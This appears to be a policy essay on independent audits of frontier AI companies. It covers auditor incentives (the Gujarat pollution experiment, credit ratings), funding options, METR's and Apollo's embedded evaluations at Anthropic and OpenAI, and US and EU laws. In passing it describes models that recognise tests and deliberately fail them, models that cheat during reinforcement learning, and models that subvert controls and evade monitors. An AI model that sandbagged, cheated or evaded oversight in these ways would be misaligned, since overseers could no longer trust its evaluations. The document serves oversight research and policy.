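The early 2027 date for level 3 looks optimistic. Several developers have promised to host embedded evaluators, whose access could eventually resemble what level 3 requires. But level 3 also requires the authority to examine anything, payment from someone other than the company, and reliable compute accounting. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions.

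There are also few people to do the work. At the end of 2025, specialist organisations probably had only a few hundred full-time employees assessing the safety of frontier AI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described plans for trial audits by his institute, which aimed to get the practice started rather than carry it out at scale.

### Is the science good enough?

Critics object that deeper audits can't help much if nobody knows how to test an AI model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest systems effectively. Having several models interact adds more sources of variation, and she called the result "a mess". Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI,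 wrote that models had become so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" for how they behave when they think nobody is watching.

The objection is serious for the first half of the hacking claim. A level 4 auditor could be almost certain that a company had reported its tests honestly, and the claim could still be false because the tests were poor. More access and better cryptography wouldn't fix that. The Center for Democracy and Technology gives a related warning in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential risks and protect companies more than people. A confident certificate based on weak tests could have both effects.

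Evaluators reply that weak evidence is better than none, and that some of it isn't weak. Mallen himself thinks there is now "pretty strong evidence" that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, considers evaluations some of the best evidence about model safety, but says it is hard to know at any given time whether they are sufficient. Both men work for organisations that test AI models, so they have a stake in the answer.

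One working attack is also enough to refute a claim that something "cannot" happen, however poorly researchers understand the model in general. Apollo Research proposes organising embedded evaluations around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. Falsifying a claim depends less on mature science than verifying it does, but the claim must be specific. If a company says only that its model poses an acceptable risk, an auditor has little to refute.

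The second half of the claim hardly depends on the science of evaluation. An auditor can establish whether the company ran the required tests, left out bad results, changed a pass mark after seeing the scores or released the model over its safety team's objection. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for this kind of check, calling on evaluators to examine companies' training, deployment, oversight and safeguard practices as well as their models. Financial auditors have long done similar work, but their record of detecting deliberate fraud is weak.

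A procedural audit protects the public only as well as the procedure does. Suppose the procedure allows a company to release a model once it fails a certain hacking test. If the model deliberately fails because it recognises the test, an auditor will correctly report that the company followed its rules, even if the model is dangerous. The same audit protects the public much better if the procedure requires stronger safeguards whenever the tests are inconclusive. The auditor then has to show only that the company couldn't rule out the danger and added the safeguards it had promised, without having to prove what the model can do.

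## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

An auditor with full access and enough skill to find a problem may still leave it out of the report if reporting it would mean losing the next contract. This risk is common because the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on what happens when someone else does both comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

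Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. Plants hired and paid their own auditors, but no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator also recertified auditors every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports.

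The safeguards did little good. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the measurements for what they were paid. Industry went to court to have the scheme abolished because the regulator didn't follow up on the reports, while the regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use.

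Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system for two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in two industrial regions to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
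| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000–52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Re-measurement by a second team | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced, for a random 20% of readings |

The second team came from engineering colleges and measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the second team's. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

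Towards the end, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gases, but the colleges found 59% of plants above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Many auditors had apparently made up readings that would pass without attracting attention.

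Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 84% of readings as within the limit, while the second team found 56% at the same plants. The new system cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. If auditors never failed a reading that should have passed, around 34% of passes were false under the old system and 8% under the new one.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants that hadn't hired them. So the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms joining the new system.

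A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, than at plants in the comparison group. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because of how the regulator penalised plants. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More accurate reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

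Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but warn that both figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Several changes at once

The researchers introduced all the parts of the new system together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the re-measurement.

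The parts probably depended on one another. If only the fee had risen, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors known to be lenient would have kept attracting clients despite the re-measurement. And without re-measurement, plants could have bribed whichever auditor they were randomly assigned.

There are hints that two of the parts, pay for accuracy and re-measurement, each helped. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began in the second year. The researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else that changed at the same moment could explain the jump. Auditors whose work the second team had recently re-measured also became more accurate at plants under the old system, which suggests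 they had begun to fear checks there too.

A regulator that copied only the central pool therefore couldn't count on an 80% fall in false passes. This matters for AI because the public debate has focused on other questions. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists open questions about outside evaluators' funding, their access and whom they report to, but not about who will repeat their work.

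Gujarat is also an easy case in some respects, because a second team can remeasure a chimney ten days later more easily than it can repeat a judgment about whether managers took a warning seriously. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the second team might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, show how payment by the client can reward leniency when much more money is involved. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes how a bank whose bundle didn't get the top grade could take it to a more accommodating agency, a practice known as rating shopping. The government had certified the agencies,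 but strict ones still lost business to lenient ones.

Punishment was also slow. In Scholl's account, an agency could expect penalties for bad ratings to come about a decade later, and they were never large enough to threaten its survival. Suppose an agency gains $1 million from an inflated rating, keeps the money and has a 50% chance of being punished. An immediate penalty of $2 million would cancel the gain on average. If the penalty comes ten years later, and the agency values future money at 10% less for each year of delay, it has to be about $5.7 million.

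Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that measured the bias. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex loan packages more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

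Strobl and Xia's result suggests that an auditor's bias, like a company's, can grow with how much it stands to gain or lose. If so, letting developers pay their auditors is most dangerous for the highest-stakes audits. These are the most thorough and expensive, so the auditor has the largest fee to lose.

In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general that clients would pay for ratings up front. This stopped clients from withholding the fee after a bad rating, but they could still choose a more lenient agency next time.

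### Six ways to pay for AI audits

A company can influence an auditor by choosing who gets the job, even if someone else pays, so a funding arrangement has to settle both who chooses and who pays.

| Who would pay | Who would choose the auditor | What a harsh report could cost the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The company | The next contract |
| All developers, through a levy | A regulator or another independent body | Little, if the fee is fixed |
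| An insurer | The insurer | Little, unless the insurer fears losing the customer |
| Donors | The auditor, with the company's consent | Access to the company |
| The government | The government | Political support |
| The company, in a licensed market | The company, from an approved list | Future clients |

Anthropic uses two of these arrangements. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly as an embedded evaluator, while the nonprofits it is talking to would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and evaluators have published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic says outside evaluators must be economically and operationally independent of the company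 they assess. Accenture does not seem to meet that condition. It may still do careful work, but readers of a favourable report will have to wonder whether the joint business affected it.

A levy would come closest to Gujarat's central pool. Each developer would pay a fixed amount regardless of the findings, and an independent body would appoint the auditors. The cost shouldn't be an obstacle for a large developer. If a deep audit costs $5 million a year, five years would cost $25 million, at most 2.5% of what Anthropic expects to invest in AI safety over the same period. Setting up a body that the developers don't control would be harder.

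Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if a client is more dangerous than it looks. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. Brundage told Fortune that insurers are interested in AI audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). But unlike a boiler explosion, which destroys the owner's property, an AI disaster could mainly harm strangers. An insurer that covers losses up to $500 million also has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $100 billion one.

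An auditor funded by donors still needs the company's goodwill, because the company can refuse it access. Donors may also prefer certain findings. Some of METR's donors, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, support work on catastrophic risks and might welcome alarming results. In its reviews, METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, which is some evidence that its donors don't dictate its conclusions.

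The case for using public bodies as auditors is strongest where the risks are most severe. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine settings, mostly American. Government did more of the auditing where risks were severe and uncertain, claims were costly to verify and the information was sensitive, as in cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private firms could do simpler tests and audit security and governance.

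That comparison shows how countries divide the work but doesn't measure how well each division protects people. Aviation safety is one of the settings where government is heavily involved, yet the FAA overruled its own experts at Boeing's request. Public bodies can also be slow to hire and to move money to new problems.

### The case for licensed verifiers

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, favours a market of private verifiers. As Scholl describes his proposal, the government would set outcome-based safety standards and license private "independent verification organisations" to check whether developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would need a certificate from a licensed verifier and would get partial protection from lawsuits in return. A verifier that failed to ensure that developers met the standards could lose its licence.

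Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar idea, called regulatory markets, in 2023. The private regulators they proposed could also penalise developers, whereas a verifier in Fathom's version could only refuse or withdraw a certificate, and would lose a customer by doing so.

Elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would work out how to measure it. Private verifiers can offer higher salaries than most governments and change their tests without waiting for new legislation. A verifier that invented a faster or more accurate test would win customers, so competition could improve the science of testing, which badly needs it. The government would need to supervise only a few verifiers, not understand every new model. These advantages matter when developers release new models every few months. However, one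 of the people who proposed the idea works for a company that would be choosing its own regulator.

### The objection that audits give false assurance

Scholl expects such a market to repeat the failure of the rating agencies. Developers want as little oversight as possible, and a verifier that asks for more than the legal minimum will lose customers to one that doesn't, so verifiers would compete on speed and cost.

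In some markets, buyers would correct this. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because they don't want it to burn down. Scholl argues that AI buyers may not care as much, because some of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people, and that some buyers might even see light checks as a sign that the developer is focusing on useful features.

A lax audit does the most damage when people believe it. In Gujarat the regulator already distrusted the reports, so false ones wasted money but probably misled few officials. Before 2008, many investors trusted the top credit rating and bought loans they might otherwise have avoided. A certificate that also protected a developer from lawsuits would make the problem worse, because the developer would have less reason to be careful.

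Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a lax verifier certifies nine of them along with all the safe ones. A certified model then has a 9.1% chance of being dangerous, barely lower than the 10% for an unchecked model. If the government relaxed its own checks on certified models, the public would be worse off than without the verifier.

### Keeping private auditors honest

One response is to have another body oversee the auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in the early 2000s after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had overlooked signs of fraud. Andersen had also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. After the collapse, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them.

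The Gujarat case suggests that a regulator needs a regular way to detect dishonest auditors as well as the power to punish them. The regulator there could already strike off dishonest auditors, but it had no routine means of identifying them until a second team repeated their measurements. An overseer of AI auditors would likewise need to repeat some of their tests instead of waiting for a disaster to expose bad audits.

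The fewer false passes an auditor gives, the more audits the overseer must repeat to find one. If a third of the auditor's passes are false, as in Gujarat, repeating ten of them gives a 98% chance of finding at least one false pass. If one in 50 is false, the overseer must repeat 149 for a 95% chance. Frontier developers release far fewer than 149 models a year, so the overseer would have to repeat individual tests within each audit as well as review the final verdict.

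Another reply is to assign auditors at random, so that developers can't pick lenient ones. Scholl points out that this removes the competition for customers that was supposed to drive innovation. But auditors could compete on accuracy. The government could give more work or higher pay to those whose results held up when someone repeated the audit, as the researchers did in the second year of the Gujarat experiment. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit audits of AI companies.

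Making companies change auditors every few years is weaker, because an auditor who must leave one client still has to please the next. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were inventing readings. Three former chairmen of the American stock market regulator supported mandatory rotation in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

Holding verifiers liable for harm caused by a careless certificate could also discourage leniency. But a verifier with $10 million in assets can't pay for a $10 billion disaster, and governments hesitate to impose a penalty that would destroy one of the few large firms in a market. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022, faced a fine of just $745,000. Compulsory insurance would make more money available for victims and give the insurer a reason to watch the verifier.

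Together, these measures would answer much of Scholl's objection where a second team can repeat the tests. They would also make the market more like public inspection by private contractors, since the government would assign the work, set the fees and check the results.

### The supply of auditors in 2026

METR has gone further than most to avoid financial ties. It takes no payment from the companies it assesses and refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. But if a company stopped letting METR use its models for free, METR would have to pay for access or run fewer tests.

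Donations have nevertheless paid for rapid growth. In 2024 METR and the research organisation RAND shared a commitment of about $38 million (RAND, 2024). By August 2026 METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

Brundage's institute, AVERI, has a different policy. Kahn reports that it accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. This creates a smaller conflict of interest than it would for METR, because AVERI promotes audits and standards and doesn't plan to become a regular auditor. But its funders also include Fathom and an AI insurance company, which both have an interest in how audits develop. At its launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff over two years.

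Qualified auditors are scarcer than the money to pay them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR competes directly with AI companies for staff, because it has to follow the latest safety research to judge the companies' arguments. Brundage suggests building teams from accounting firms, security testers, safety nonprofits and universities, since few individuals have all the necessary skills. This would ease the shortage sooner for audits of company records and security than for the most specialised tests of models.

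METR's website lists 25 technical staff. Six METR researchers received employee-level access at Anthropic in October. If METR sent six technical staff to each of four developers, it would have one left for its other work. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public auditing body for a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees.

There are too few auditors to audit every frontier system in depth, so it makes sense to send the best teams to the most dangerous ones. But the shortage also weakens the safeguards on the auditors. Assigning auditors at random does little good if only one organisation can assess a particular danger. A regulator will hesitate to strike that organisation off, and nobody else may be able to repeat its tests. A levy could pay to train a second team for each of the most serious dangers. Even if the first team could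 do all the work, without a second the public would have no way to find out how often the first is wrong.

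## What access do outside evaluators now have inside AI companies?

Until the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators mostly saw only what a developer chose to send them. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". By the end of November both companies had signed agreements, but only METR's agreement with Anthropic came close to that level of access.

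### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this kind of access. The broadcaster CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic sometimes shares details of the architecture, and that the arrangement separates the team from its colleagues at METR. The separation presumably protects Anthropic's secrets, since METR also works with Anthropic's rivals, but the six could find it harder to get help with sensitive evidence.

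Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, these include the same three kinds of information. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This should discourage Anthropic from redacting things that are merely embarrassing, although readers won't be able to judge who is right in a dispute.

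Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. The top tier, where METR is the only evaluator, adds employee-like access.

SecureBio, at the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. A detailed account of how a model could help build a weapon might help someone build one, which is a good reason to redact those details but not to require approval for the whole report. An approval requirement would also let Anthropic block a harmless sentence saying that it had underestimated the risk.

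Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will look for weaknesses in models, assess their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. In October, Anthropic said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

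### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations.

| Organisation | Task | Reported duration | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Four months | Access covers only agreed claims, models and periods |
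| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | None | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | None | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | No publication of results about internal-only models |

Apollo will send six people, who will study "subversion", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The term means a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment, or the controls on any of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will test: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that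 monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Some of these claims are specific enough that a single clear counterexample could refute them.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or commercial reasons. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps this promise, because almost any damaging document about an unreleased model is also commercially sensitive.

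METR has more freedom but a narrower subject. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, which can teach it to cheat. METR will choose what to investigate within the training run, using saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and records from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring.

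Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce will work with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read their raw written reasoning, and will see selected tests and a large number of transcripts. It can request more access, but OpenAI can refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

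Goodfire's work is the least like an independent audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. It plans to publish some findings, and its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the work gives the public little assurance because its main audience is OpenAI.

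### How the two arrangements compare

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | METR, within a broad brief covering risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI and each assessor agree on it in advance |
| Access to people | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Control over publication | Redactions only in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information generally, plus special rules for staff statements and internal models |
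| Duration | No reported end date | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| More access for more dangerous models | No reported rule | No reported rule |

Neither company seems to have promised more access as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic's access tiers depend on the evaluator, and the team examining weapons that could kill very large numbers of people has fewer rights than METR. OpenAI did choose its largest reinforcement learning run for METR's first assessment, which is a sensible place to look for new dangers. But Transluce's terms bar it from publishing results about internal-only models, which may be the most capable. An unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and under these terms the board committee could read Transluce's findings about such a model but the public could not.

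OpenAI's programme also falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI doesn't mention the pledge and instead presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that it and other developers signed in September. He still welcomes the programme, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to start it. The company had no legal obligation to do so, but it was under political pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in the same week.

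OpenAI defends itself by saying that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. There is some evidence for the second claim, because OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. Anthropic also acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

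The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, to let evaluators publish promptly, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI partly meets the last request, since Apollo and Transluce have both secured the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. OpenAI's rules for talking to staff are much further from what METR proposed.

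METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also proposes assessing whether a company's past incidents and the way it trains its models could be hiding worse misalignment, whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. OpenAI's announced work with METR covers alignment and monitoring but not the speed of research, which was the subject of METR's most striking findings at Anthropic.

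Google, Meta and xAI signed the same White House accord but do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators by the end of November. They have worked with outside evaluators before, though that doesn't show they will let one work inside the company. METR lists Google DeepMind and Meta among its partners in earlier trial assessments, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* names xAI among the companies that have given METR access to models.

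### What staff can tell an evaluator

An auditor can learn what happened from records, but employees can often say which records matter. Boeing's regulators didn't know what to ask about MCAS, and one conversation with the right engineer might have told them. Staff can also describe doubts that nobody wrote down, which may be the only evidence of complacency. "They tell you what you're missing," says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

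Suppose five of 100 employees know about a problem, and an auditor interviews 15 of the 100 at random. If everyone speaks freely, the auditor has a 56% chance of hearing about the problem. If fear makes each of the five only 10% likely to mention it, the auditor's chance falls to 7%. If the company chooses the 15 and leaves out those five, the auditor won't hear about it.

OpenAI approves the employees whom Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore can't report a problem through Apollo without OpenAI finding out. Von Arx says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

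Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

A rule like this is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip, and a good auditor looks for a second source. But the rule lets the company decide whether an employee's statement counts as evidence when no records support it. OpenAI also learns from a request for confirmation that somebody talked. If only a few approved people know about the matter, OpenAI may guess who it was, so a cautious employee may say nothing.

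In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them claimed the dismissals were over contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denied. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back".

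The public evidence doesn't settle why OpenAI dismissed them, since former employees may have a grievance and an employer may have reasons it can't publish. The remaining staff don't know the reasons either, so the dismissals could make them less candid with Apollo and METR even if OpenAI's denial is true. OpenAI could reduce this effect by letting assessors interview staff privately and promising not to ask who said what.

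Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is a better starting point, but it doesn't guarantee that employees will feel safe criticizing the company. They may also hold shares in it, which would give them a financial reason to keep quiet.

### Can six people cover a frontier company?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up and would inevitably leave some things unreviewed.

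METR's earlier work at Anthropic gives an idea of how much six people can do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment of research speed took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks. The staff held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. At that rate, six people each working 46 weeks a year could answer about ten such questions in that time. Apollo's six people at OpenAI will have a similar amount of time, about 26 person-weeks for each of their four claims, if they work full time for four months.

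Ten careful answers a year would give the public far more than it has had so far, but would leave most of the company unexamined. Anthropic released several models in the autumn of 2026 alone, and each raises questions about cyberattacks, biological weapons, sabotage and security. Krell is therefore right that nobody should treat a favourable report from six people as a verdict on the whole company.

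Auditors can be useful without reading everything if the company can't predict where they will look. That depends on METR choosing its own questions, so a team of six with a broad brief can have more influence than another team of six whose subjects the company approved months earlier.

AI can also help a small team read a large archive. Anthropic gave METR free AI use, most of which went to data analysis. But if an auditor relies on the company's own model to search the company's records, a flaw in the model could hide evidence of that flaw. The auditor can reduce this risk by also using another developer's model, though Anthropic may not want its records to pass through a competitor's system.

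Krell's proposed test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. Under this test, the number of evaluators should grow with the stakes, and neither company appears to have committed to that.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. According to Boero, Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience.

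The difference in legal power matters even more. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, who belong to an agency that can demand documents and order changes. Anthropic invited METR in. METR can criticise a decision publicly, but it can't delay a model's release or make Anthropic fix anything. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could protest but would lose its access.

METR can publish its conclusions, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners. Examiners' findings are mostly confidential, so depositors seldom learn them. Publicity can put pressure on a company that depends on the trust of customers and investors, especially one about to sell shares.

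Banking also shows that presence alone isn't enough. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them in time. An evaluator who can only publish findings might face the same problem sooner, since a developer can release a new model within weeks of a warning.

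### What the evaluators have published

As of 23 November, METR's list of publications included nothing from the six-person team. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that its report will describe the team's scope, access and limitations. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI will run into January. Apollo plans two reports, one on what training rewards and one on testing, internal use and detection.

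The closest thing to a result is METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described that work as separate from the commitment to embedded evaluators. The terms were also different. METR writes that Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, which let the company remove so much of the evidence.

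The redactions matter because METR's evidence was open to more than one interpretation. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. Outside researchers could help decide between these explanations if they had the data.

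Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to test. In her view, nobody can develop proper safety standards while the evidence stays hidden behind expert judgment. Embedded evaluators can't fully answer this objection because their access depends on keeping secrets, but Apollo's four claims are at least a step towards testable claims.

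The October agreement should let METR publish more than it could in November, since Anthropic can now redact only certain categories of information. How much more depends on how Anthropic interprets those categories. Its October announcement gave computing power and training as examples of information it couldn't share publicly. If Anthropic treats these details as part of a model's architecture, the embedded team's first report could have the same gaps.

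## Which laws require an outside audit, and what triggers it?

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer to undergo an independent audit. METR, for example, works inside Anthropic only by invitation. Illinois has passed a law that will require audits from 2028. The European Union already expects outsiders to test the riskiest models, but through a code that companies can decline to sign.

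The tables compare the main measures. SB means Senate Bill, AB means Assembly Bill, and "operations" means the arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | What outsiders must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force, with fines possible since August 2026; signing the code is optional | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Under the code, each large-scale risk from the model, with exemptions |
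| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million a year | Nothing |
| California SB 813 | Signed; state rules due by January 2028 | Auditors that want state recognition | Nothing, since audits are optional |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; registration compulsory from January 2029 | Auditors of AI systems | Nothing, since it regulates auditors only |
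| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | As SB 53 | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits from January 2028 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million a year | Every year, compliance with the act and the company's own framework |
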